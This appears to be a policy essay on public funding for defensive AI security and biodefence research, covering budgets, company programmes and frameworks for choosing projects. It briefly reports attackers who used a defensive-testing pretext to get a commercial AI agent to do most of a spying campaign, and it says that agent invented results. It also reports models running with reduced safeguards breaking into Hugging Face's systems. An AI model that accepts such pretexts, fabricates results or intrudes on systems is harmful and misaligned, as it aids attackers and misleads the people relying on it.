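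The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took a milder view of research on automated flaw-finding. It advised researchers to proceed cautiously, and pointed out that scientists in other fields had reviewed their safety precautions when similar concerns arose and then resumed their work. This advice was practical when, as EFF put it, only a small community of experts did such research. AI companies now sell models that find flaws, so a pause among publicly funded researchers would stop only part of the work, and perhaps the part done by the researchers most interested in fixing the flaws they find.

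### The biodefence precedent

A similar argument has already taken place over biodefence, the protection of people from biological attack. In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Civilian biodefence spending then rose from less than $1 billion a year to several billion. This included Project BioShield, a ten-year, $5.6 billion programme to buy vaccines and treatments. Universities and government agencies also built more laboratories to study dangerous germs. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that no single agency was responsible for determining how many of these laboratories the country needed or what risks they created together.

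By then the FBI had concluded that the letters came from inside the biodefence programme. Its suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tested the case. In its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and suggested that he had wanted to rescue the struggling anthrax vaccine programme he had spent his career on.

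The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It concluded in 2011 that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's laboratory, but it was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The council did not examine the rest of the investigation or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

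If the FBI was right, the attacker and his materials came from a defensive programme, and perhaps his motive did too. But the letters came before the great increase in spending, so they are not evidence that the increase caused an attack. They are better evidence of the danger from trusted insiders, which is a reason for care when a programme expands and gives many more people access.

The expansion led to a long dispute about "gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new abilities, sometimes making it more dangerous. In 2011 two teams with American public funding reported that they had modified bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought such work would help health officials recognise threatening strains early and prepare vaccines. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse, and doubted that the benefits justified the risk.

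Flu researchers voluntarily paused these experiments for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals. An executive order of May 2025 again told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The US government has therefore been willing to stop protective research that looked too dangerous, but it stopped only one kind of experiment and kept paying for vaccines, treatments and detection.

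The comparison between biodefence and AI works best for the risk from insiders and for suspicion between states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets countries keep germs for protective purposes, so an outsider who learns of a stock still has to judge its owner's intentions. The same is true of a collection of software flaws. In both fields, a larger programme also means more people who know how to cause harm.

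The comparison with gain-of-function work is weaker for the research itself. A gain-of-function experiment can create a threat that did not exist before, whereas a flaw-finding tool usually reveals a weakness that an attacker might have found anyway. Defenders can also write and distribute a software patch in days, while a new vaccine normally takes years. An AI agent that breaks into networks on its own is closer to the gain-of-function case because it creates a new ability to attack. It may also be harder to contain than a germ, since a thief can copy software without a laboratory or special skill.

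Halting public funding would also slow dangerous AI work less than it would slow the disputed work on viruses. Governments paid for much of the virus work and could stop a good deal of it by withdrawing their money, but private companies would continue to develop AI models that can find and exploit flaws. A halt would do more to slow the work those companies have less reason to pay for, such as testing patches on old hospital equipment.

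## The case that more public money is not the remedy

People can oppose more public spending on defensive research even if they believe that the country needs better defences and that the research is safe. The Trump administration argues that CISA should concentrate on its main tasks and can do so with a smaller budget. Others expect companies and donors to pay for defence, or think that ordinary security measures would achieve more than new AI.

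### A smaller CISA with a narrower mission

According to MeriTalk, the administration says that restructuring CISA would return the agency to its core responsibilities, particularly defending federal networks and protecting critical infrastructure. The White House's 2026 budget request also promised to remove programmes that duplicated state and federal ones. This reasoning is sound where programmes do overlap. If two agencies send a water company the same warning, cancelling one saves money without reducing security.

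The proposed cuts don't fit this rationale very well, because they would also apply to critical infrastructure protection, which includes the briefings on threats to water systems that Slotkin defended. LoSapio did not commit to keeping the briefings.

At his hearing on 19 November 2026, LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, described CISA as one of the country's few truly defensive cybersecurity agencies. When Slotkin asked whether he would recommend a larger or smaller budget, he declined to choose. He promised to find out where the gaps were and to return to ask for money if the agency needed it. He said that more money does not necessarily mean more security, but that "spending money on the right solutions in the right ways" reduces risk.

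Few people would disagree with that, but it doesn't support a cut. A gap analysis is a sensible basis for a budget, and it would be more useful before a proposed $385 million reduction than after it.

Better support comes from Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, which reported that experts questioned how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. Cancelling a programme that never worked does little harm, but doubts about a whole agency don't show which of its programmes failed. The article also reports that CISA's acting director planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles, which suggests that the earlier departures had left the agency short of staff it needed.

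The administration has also given some of CISA's work to others. A draft executive order described by Axios would have had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, with help from CISA, the National Security Agency and the White House. CISA already had the central role in warning about such flaws. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Having new bodies do an existing agency's job could create the duplication that the administration wants to remove.

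This whole dispute is mostly about operations, so even a convincing case for a smaller CISA would not settle whether to fund research.

### What companies and donors have offered

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing the model to the public, the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

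The credits are less generous than the same amount in cash. Anthropic sets the price of its own model, so $100 million in credits probably costs the company less than that. Recipients can spend the credits only on the model. They can use cash to pay people to write patches, but cash made up only about 4 per cent of the total. Once the credits run out, participants pay for what they use.

In October the company replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, announced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The first level covers defensive work, and infrastructure operators, security teams and open-source maintainers can apply for it, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The second also allows an organisation to test its own systems with authorised attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for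 a small group, jointly vetted by Anthropic and the US government, that tests systems such as power grids. Glasswing's existing members move to this level. The change partly addresses the complaint that only large companies benefit, although a small utility still needs a subscription and someone who knows how to use the model.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet, launched in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits, offers maintainers more direct help. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Python, Go and cURL, a data-transfer tool used by many programs, among the first participants. Security engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write and test a patch. Projects also receive ChatGPT Pro subscriptions and credits for OpenAI's models, but the company did not state the dollar value of its support.

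*Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. Trail of Bits' engineers proposed 64 code changes and reported 51 problems. OpenAI said that projects had accepted dozens of patches. The engineers also built reusable tools, including a fuzzing laboratory that they set up in less than a day rather than the several weeks they would normally expect. A government might once have funded this kind of research, so it is good evidence that companies can replace some public grants.

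Philanthropy could eventually provide much larger sums. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes technical work to reduce many kinds of AI risk. It has not said how much of the money will go to cyber defence.

The OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. If it divided that minimum equally, AI resilience would get $250 million, which is less than the proposed cut to CISA and would have to cover more than cybersecurity.

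The money also depends on OpenAI's success. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and said it would be worth more as the company succeeded. A crash in AI shares would reduce its value, and companies might cut their own security programmes at the same time.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Private money has paid for a great deal of searching for flaws. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity. Only Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives a number of patches, more than 9,300, or about 7 per cent of the total number of flaws.

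These figures are rough because they rest on 33 reports from partners who classified their findings in different ways, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explained. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. The share patched would also be wrong if some partners reported the flaws they found but not the ones they fixed.

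Records are better for open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the possible flaws its models have found. By 2 November the count was 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review. They had patched 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

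Volunteers are a large part of the explanation. Anthropic reported in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Meanwhile, business customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to those customers fixing their own code, which is close to what the public-good argument predicts.

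Anthropic also gave more temporary reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The first reason weakened over the summer, at least for the oldest reports. By November the company was holding serious reports more than 90 days old and past its own publication deadline, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

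From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish new serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90. It argues that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw private protects users for less time. That is reasonable, and the company will agree to longer timetables for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. But there is still a shortage of people to fix the flaws, and they will normally have less time to do it.

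VulnCheck, itself a security vendor, is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard. It also found that cURL had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a free Anthropic scanner, which sends its findings to maintainers without human review. Patch the Planet's engineers do that review themselves, which probably suits volunteer maintainers better, but it takes many more paid hours per flaw.

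### Whether public money replaces private money

Economists have studied many industries, though mostly outside AI security, to see whether public research money replaces private research spending or increases it. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the earlier evidence in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000). About a third of the studies they examined found that public money replaced private spending.

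Comparing firms that win grants with firms that don't is misleading, because governments tend to choose promising firms that would have spent more on research anyway. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, avoids this problem by using changes in defence research budgets, which often happen for military reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. In industries across wealthy countries and in individual French firms, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by about 5 to 6 per cent, an effect known as crowding in.

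In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) compared small firms ranked just above the cut-off for a US Energy Department research grant with firms ranked just below it. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. The effect was stronger for firms that were short of money. Much larger follow-up grants had little effect on venture funding.

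Scott Wallsten reached the opposite conclusion about an earlier period of the same federal small-business programme, which several agencies run. In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000), he found that grants replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Howell's comparison is more convincing on venture capital, but she measured money from outside investors, while Wallsten measured what firms spent themselves, so both could be right.

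Public money can also raise wages instead of producing more research. Austan Goolsbee showed in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of the increase in federal research spending went to higher pay, because the number of scientists grows slowly. The problem could be serious in AI security, where experts are scarce. A grant that let a university hire an engineer away from Patch the Planet might add very little to the country's defences.

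A grant to Anthropic or OpenAI for another flaw-finding model would probably replace money the company would have spent anyway. Howell's results give more reason to fund a small firm that wants to test patches on old hospital equipment and cannot find an investor.

The studies give less support to the hope that companies will make up for a cut. If public money draws in private money on average, withdrawing it should usually reduce private spending too. Project Glasswing began after CISA had shrunk, but Anthropic's stated reason was its new model's capabilities, which did not depend on CISA's budget.

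### Relying on companies the government cannot check

Another problem, besides the limited incentives that Ji and Lohn described, is knowing what the companies have achieved. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed Glasswing's discovery of flaws but wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy", since maintainers had patched so few of them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected most to the company's refusal to release details. Anthropic has since published much more, but it still withholds details of many unpatched flaws because attackers could use them.

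A government with its own evaluators could examine such details confidentially. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 people from several areas of national security and concluded that the US government cannot verify what AI companies claim about their products. According to Cybersecurity Dive, respondents blamed "chronic underinvestment in test and evaluation" and the lack of independent evaluation. They also worried that officials who rely on the industry's expertise could regulate in its interests.

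The survey records opinions, and people who work in national security may be inclined to want more government capacity. Even so, they ranked speed and legal frameworks, not money, as the main obstacles to dealing with AI-driven threats, which gives some support to people who doubt that larger budgets are the answer. The complaint about evaluation is still a good argument for spending more on evaluation, since a company cannot independently check itself.

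Relying on companies also makes access uncertain. Axios reported that CISA did not receive Mythos Preview at first, although other agencies did, and that it had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Whoever was responsible, CISA had to prepare the power and water companies it advises for a model it could not test. More money alone would not have fixed this, because a well-funded agency can still be left out. However, an agency with an AI chief and more influence in Washington would have been harder to overlook.

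The government can also take access away, as it did with the export controls of June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that these controls cut off Americans as well, because Anthropic could not quickly separate them from foreign users. The paper adds that the AI companies depend on continued investor confidence because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. A hospital that builds its defences around one company's model therefore depends on that company's finances and on the government's export policy.

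### Basic security before new AI

Many successful attacks could be prevented without new defences. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that AI-assisted attacks so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. In their words, "AI scales the exploitation of existing gaps." They do not think AI yet gives attackers a way into systems whose owners have done the basics well.

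Their main example is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told a commercial AI agent that it was doing defensive testing, then had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. They used mostly open-source tools and succeeded in only a few cases. The agent also invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. The campaign was new mainly in how much one group could attempt at once, and ordinary precautions become more valuable when attackers can attempt many more break-ins.

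The argument is weaker for the most recent models. Woodward and Rogoyski's paper has not been peer reviewed, and for this claim it relies on an analysis from November 2025, months before Mythos Preview. They also describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in a test, found a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No hostile group directed that attack, so it does not contradict their claim about real campaigns, but it shows that an AI system can exploit a flaw before there is a patch for organisations to install.

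Basic measures still help in such cases. A second proof of identity at login can stop an intruder who has stolen a password, and good records can reveal one who has already got in. Anthropic, which sells the newer kind of defence, told organisations to get these basics right because they improve security without depending on any single patch. IST concluded that the bottleneck was "deploying cyber defense at scale, not the technology itself", according to Cybersecurity Dive. More than eight in ten of IST's respondents thought AI was very likely to improve every defensive task they were asked about, although 57 per cent thought it was helping attackers more in the near term.

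There is some evidence that AI defences are also worth buying. IBM's annual study of data breaches found that organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved more than $2 million per incident on average, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Some of that saving probably comes from other advantages, since organisations that can afford these tools are also likely to have more staff and newer systems.

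Woodward and Rogoyski want countries to secure access to advanced AI models and keep investing in basic security, which they don't treat as a substitute for AI. They worry about under-resourced organisations with old systems, which face stronger attackers but cannot use AI defences. A small hospital in this position might benefit more from an extra technician than from a new detector.

That technician still needs a salary, so the argument for putting the basics first is about what public money should buy, and it is often a reason to spend more of it on operations. It is also consistent with funding research that makes the basics easier, such as ARPA-H's work on faster patching in hospitals.

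## The case for funding only what favours defenders

People who worry about both funding cuts and dangerous research may conclude that the choice of projects matters more than the size of the budget.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a $100 million programme spends $60 million on projects that prevent $2 of harm per dollar. It spends the other $40 million on projects that cause $3 of harm per dollar, because attackers reuse the results. The programme then prevents $120 million of harm and causes just as much. Doubling or halving every grant would not change how safe the country is. Cancelling only the harmful projects would save $40 million and avoid $120 million of harm, but officials can do this only if they can tell the two kinds of project apart before funding them.

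### From Bostrom to d/acc

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development in a 2002 essay on threats to human survival. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence which technologies came first. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. The order matters because a vaccine does far more good if it is ready a year before an engineered virus appears than a year after.

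Vitalik Buterin's version is "d/acc", short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he adds the condition that protective technology should work without anyone having to assume that "the good guys" are in charge. He thinks central authorities are often a source of danger themselves, and cites government-funded gain-of-function research, which he says may have caused the Covid pandemic, though the pandemic's origin is still disputed.

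The condition excludes some things that Bostrom's idea would allow. If everyone wore a device that constantly uploaded video for a computer to check, the police might catch more terrorists, but whoever ran the system would have enormous power. Buterin prefers air filters, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions, and more secure software.

Buterin also says less than Bostrom about slowing dangerous work. Critics concerned with AI safety told him that speeding up good technology might be enough if powerful AI were 50 years away, but not if it were three years away. He called this the most compelling argument against his original proposal and suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that were too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He regards both measures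 as stopgaps while people build better defences. The same criticism applies to research grants, which are also slow.

### Tests for choosing projects

A simple test is whether an attacker would want the finished tool. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply it to cyber defence in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, supporting only work that is clearly defensive and hard to repurpose. They accept threat detectors but exclude automated penetration testers. An intruder could use a penetration tester to break in, but would gain little from a threat detector except the chance to practise evading it.

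This strict rule would probably have excluded much of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, because the competing systems had to find flaws before they could patch them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to check whether a safety project mainly makes AI more capable in general. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags images unlike those it was trained on. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at spotting unusual ones. A researcher could therefore improve the detection score just by building a better classifier, which others would have done anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both detection and classification accuracy, and favouring methods that improve detection by more than the gain in accuracy would predict.

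A funder could do the same with software repair. Suppose a new method raises an AI agent's share of correct patches from 40 to 60 per cent, while its score on ordinary programming tasks rises from 50 to 51. The grant has mostly paid for defence. If the programming score rises from 50 to 70, the grant has probably paid for a general improvement in programming that also improves patching. But this test measures general ability rather than danger, and a specialised hacking agent could pass it easily, so a funder also needs to ask how the method could help attackers.

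*Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (Moulange, 2025) recommends two of the questions for that purpose from Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND and used to direct the US intelligence agencies' advanced research agency. How long would a major rival state need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources of Al Qaeda in the 2000s need?

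The answers are more useful when compared with an estimate of how long defenders need. If criminals could turn a flaw-finding tool against hospitals within six months, and hospitals take more than a year to install patches, publishing it would be unwise. The tool might be worth funding if the same programme also made patching much faster.

### Moulange's proposals for Britain

Moulange thinks a tool that helps both sides equally is not good enough in biology, because attackers already have the advantage. A pathogen spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Making one vial of a pathogen costs far less than making billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose from more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect people, and can keep trying after a failure. Defenders have more money and can mostly work in the open, but Moulange does not think this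 makes up for the attackers' advantages.

He therefore considers protein-design AI a poor choice for a programme meant to favour defence, even though it helps people design vaccines. He prefers tools that detect engineered organisms and trace them to a region or laboratory, since the prospect of being identified may deter attackers. His claim that such tools give attackers no advantage is probably too strong, because attackers could use a tracing tool to check whether their own work was traceable, or to make it look like another laboratory's. Restricting access to the tool would reduce this risk without losing much of the benefit, since few people need to trace a pathogen.

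His plan is for the British government to choose a priority area, develop the technologies in that area that favour defence before the others, and then make sure defenders use them. He picks chemical and biological defence, which the government's Strategic Defence Review treats as urgent.

Moulange thinks the last step is the most neglected. Researchers announce that a tool will speed up vaccine development without asking vaccine developers whether they need it. He wants funders to confirm that somebody wants the tool, give those users early prototypes and measure how much it helps them. He also wants government scientists to get the newest AI models first, and complains that many colleagues working on pandemic preparedness have had no special access from any major AI company.

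To measure this, he suggests randomised trials with expert defenders. Researchers already run randomised trials on whether AI helps students do laboratory biology, to estimate the danger from inexperienced attackers. Trials with both groups would give a funder some evidence about which side a tool helps more, at least on the tasks tested.

Britain has since offered money for some of this work. In 2026 UK Defence Innovation's *Biosecurity Frontiers* invited proposals for detecting biological threats, for AI that helps develop diagnostics, treatments and vaccines, and for protective systems other than drugs. The *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) also mention tools for tracing a threat's origin. According to Digital Watch's *UK Defence Innovation opens Biosecurity Frontiers competition with up to £2 million*, the government expected to fund five to seven projects for up to 12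 months each. That is enough time to build a prototype, but probably not to get it adopted, which is what Moulange cares about most.

The general approach has wider support. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government institutes, agreed on priorities for AI safety research. The priorities included AI tools that favour cyber defenders, faster patching of critical infrastructure and worldwide screening of DNA orders. The contributors also gave society's resilience its own heading, because attempts to prevent harm had proved insufficient. But they did not all agree on how to rank the priorities, so the list is little help to a funder who can afford only one of two projects on it.

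### Giving defenders access first

A funder can also make a dual-use tool safer by controlling who gets it. In June 2025 policy researchers proposed "differential access", in which AI developers give defenders powerful tools earlier or on better terms than other people. They thought developers paid too much attention to misuse and too little to whether important defenders could use a model.

If a tool is not very dangerous, the developer promotes access to it. The developer could do this by publishing the model, or by offering discounts and early trials to firms that protect power companies.

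For riskier tools, the developer vets users and gives them different permissions. A company that makes operating systems might get almost full access. An independent security researcher might be allowed to build a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a named target. The public would get a version that refuses both requests. Anthropic's three levels of access follow a similar pattern.

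For the most dangerous tools, the developer denies access by default, and only a handful of approved people use the model. They might use it to find a flaw and report it to the software company, or to stage a realistic attack on a power company and explain how to stop similar attacks. Denying access to all defenders would leave them unprepared if a hostile state built or stole a similar model.

To choose among these options, a developer would test the model's hacking skill and rate it on a scale from none to that of a well-funded state. If the model had an apprentice's skill in one area and a state's skill in another, the developer would use the higher rating. The developer would also consider how securely each defender could handle the model and how much others depend on that defender. A small water utility might be important but unable to protect a powerful model, so the developer could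 give access to the security firm that serves it.

Governments would pay for early research and prototypes, as DARPA did with its contest, and build sites where companies can test products on industrial equipment. They could subsidise tools for utilities and protect developers and researchers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules. A government might also run the most restricted models itself and offer the results as a service. Some companies would hesitate to let the government test their systems, because an intelligence agency might keep a flaw secret and use it for spying, or a regulator might punish them for having one.

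Like other limits on access, differential access only delays attackers. "The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones.

### Four projects compared

The table applies the tests to three AI projects and to indoor air cleaning, which needs no AI. The verdicts are judgement calls, and a particular proposal could be better or worse than its category.

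| Project | Who benefits | What an attacker could reuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting old code in safer languages | Everyone who installs the new version | Clues to flaws in the old version | Fund, with money for testing and installation |
| Automated flaw-finding | Software makers who can patch quickly, and their users | Nearly everything | Fund only with staged release and paid repair |
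| Screening DNA orders | The whole population | Lists of dangerous sequences, and the screening program for practice | Fund, but keep the sensitive parts secret |
| Indoor air cleaning | People who share a building | Almost nothing | Fund without secrecy or staged release |

Much old software is written in C, a language that lets a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rewriting a program in Rust can remove flaws that nobody has found yet, so defenders do not have to find each one before an attacker does. DARPA has a programme to automate this rewriting.

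The rewritten program may contain new mistakes, and anyone who compares it with the original may learn where the original was weak. If the money runs out before hospitals can test and install the new version, the project may leave them worse off. The project also shows that the tests can give conflicting results, since an attacker gains little from the finished software, but a model that translates code well has probably become better at programming in general.

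Whether flaw-finding favours defenders depends much more on the conditions. In an invented example, a tool finds 1,000 flaws and maintainers can patch 100 a month. If they get the tool three months before attackers do, 700 flaws remain when the attacks begin. Funding twice as many repairs a month reduces this to 400. If the head start is also extended to six months, maintainers can patch all the flaws, though users still have to install the patches. Keeping the tool secret indefinitely would not work as well, because attackers can develop their own.

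DNA screening needs more secrecy, because an attacker with a copy of the system could keep altering an order until it passed. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software sometimes missed them. They told the screening companies before publishing, and arranged for a biosecurity organisation to control access to the most sensitive data. Publishing all the data openly would have considerably weakened the case for their research. Screening protects people only if most manufacturers do it, since an attacker can take an order to one that doesn't.

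Air cleaning passes every test, so a programme that funds only AI would miss one of the safest ways to spend its money. Filters and ventilation reduce the spread of ordinary flu as well as engineered viruses, so they are useful even if nobody attacks. They do nothing against diseases that spread through water or food. A building's owner pays to install them while visitors get much of the benefit, which is a reason for public support.

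### Whether officials can choose well

One objection is that officials cannot predict how people will use a technology. The tool for making molecules less toxic would probably have looked safe to most funders, yet researchers easily made it produce more toxic ones. Moulange acknowledges that central planning is difficult but sets the problem aside.

Buterin takes it more seriously. He worries that central planners focus on present conditions, and that public-goods funding rewards what sounds good and favours insiders. He also doubts that people can judge the absolute value of a project. In one study, people offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

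Buterin's remedy is to ask jurors which of two projects contributes more to an outcome, and by how much. Each juror answers only a few questions, and competing AI models estimate the remaining answers. Buterin designed this for open-source projects, but a research agency could use the same kind of comparison. It might ask security experts which of two proposals would help hospitals more relative to their attackers, though the experts could be wrong about both proposals.

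Officials do not have to predict every use, though, because they can fund a project in stages and stop if the results look dangerous. They can also pay someone to look for possible misuses before the work begins. Reversing the toxicity tool was so simple that a reviewer with that job might have thought of it.

### Whether defensive skills can be separated

A second difficulty is that a model's defensive skills are often the same as its general ones. To separate them, developers can train a smaller model to copy only the skills a defender needs, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from an existing model. They can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, or filter its answers, but users often find ways around these limits. Nobody yet knows how reliably the first two methods remove dangerous skills while keeping the model useful.

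Separating defensive from offensive uses looks close to impossible for flaw-finding. Funders can avoid part of the problem by paying for things other than better models, such as equipment for testing patches on infusion pumps. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond similarly to researchers who say they must advance general capabilities to study safety. They argue that plenty of others are already advancing those capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. A public programme that did this would depend on the AI companies for its models, but would speed up their work less than one that trained its own.

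### Who is left out

Restricted access also favours large organisations. A bank's security department can pass a vetting process, but a rural clinic with one technician may struggle to. Independent researchers, who find many flaws in open-source software, may have no employer to vouch for them. Buterin would also object, because the developer or government that decides who counts as a defender gains the kind of central power he distrusts.

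The best reply is that many small organisations need the patches more than the tool, and governments can pay security firms to serve those that cannot afford help. Independent researchers are harder to help this way because they need to use the model themselves. A developer could let them work in a secure online laboratory that records their activity, though some would object to being monitored.

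Giving everyone access would solve the problem of fairness, but each organisation with access is one more place a thief could steal it from, and small utilities are often the easiest to steal from.

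## How much governments spend, and what has been cut

The four positions differ on three factual questions: whether public money for defence is short, whether adversaries gain when governments cut it, and whether defensive AI research helps defenders more than attackers. Budgets partly answer the first. In the United States, the clearest cuts have been to operations, above all at CISA. The record on research is mixed and harder to interpret, because the budgets below have no line called "defensive AI research" and any total depends on which programmes it includes.

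Headlines about American cuts can also refer to different stages of the budget process. The president requests an amount for each agency, and House and Senate committees propose their own amounts in bills, but only an enacted law sets what the agency may spend. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the cuts proposed for it had still not been enacted in late November.

### The amounts

House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security* puts the 2026 agreement for CISA at $2.6 billion, $268 million below the 2025 level and $227 million above the president's request. The 2025 level and the president's request are calculated from those differences. The 2027 House amounts come from the House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and the Treasury amounts come from MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*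 (2026).

| Body | Kind of work | Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Operations | 2025 | $2.87 billion | Enacted |
| CISA | Operations | 2026 | $2.4 billion | Requested |
| CISA | Operations | 2026 | $2.6 billion | Agreed in Congress |
| CISA | Operations | 2027 | Just over $2 billion | Requested |
| CISA | Operations | 2027 | $2.4 billion | House committee bill |
| Energy Department's cyber office | Operations and research | 2025 | $200 million | Enacted |
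| Energy Department's cyber office | Operations and research | 2026 | $190 million | Enacted |
| Energy Department's cyber office | Operations and research | 2027 | $160 million | Requested |
| Homeland Security's science and technology arm | Research | 2027 | $855 million | House committee bill |
| Treasury's cybersecurity account | Operations | 2026 | $59 million | Enacted |
| Treasury's cybersecurity account | Operations | 2027 | $59 million | Senate committee bill |
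| NSF | Research in all sciences | 2026 | $3.9 billion | Requested |
| NSF | Research in all sciences | 2026 | $8.75 billion | Enacted |
| NIST's AI testing centre | Evaluation | 2024 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | Research | 2023–25 | $29.5 million | Prizes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluation and research | Yearly | £66 million | Budget |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | Research | Several years | £59 million | Budget |

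ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British funder modelled on DARPA. Its programme looks for ways to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within safe limits.

Only small amounts are definitely for defensive AI research, and the large research budgets mostly fund other work. NSF pays for astronomy and ecology as well as computer security. The $855 million for Homeland Security's science arm includes $50 million to develop a system for detecting biological threats, which may or may not use much AI. DARPA spends around $4 billion a year, but its prizes for finding and fixing flaws came to less than 1 per cent of one year's budget.

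A proposed cut should not be counted as an actual cut. The president asked for less than half of NSF's 2025 budget, but Congress reduced it by about 3 per cent. CISA's 2026 budget fell by about 9 per cent, a little more than half the cut the president wanted.

Figures for other governments are even less specific. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its two main research and technology programmes, but this covers AI of every kind. China's central government budgeted about 398 billion yuan (roughly $55 billion) for science and technology in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before. The increase suggests a commitment to research in general, but the budget figure excludes spending by provinces and companies and does not show whether China spends more than the United States on defensive AI.

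### One proposed CISA cut, several sizes

In April 2026 the White House's budget summary proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) cited another budget document that suggested a $361 million cut. The agency's detailed request would cut $386 million and 867 posts, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

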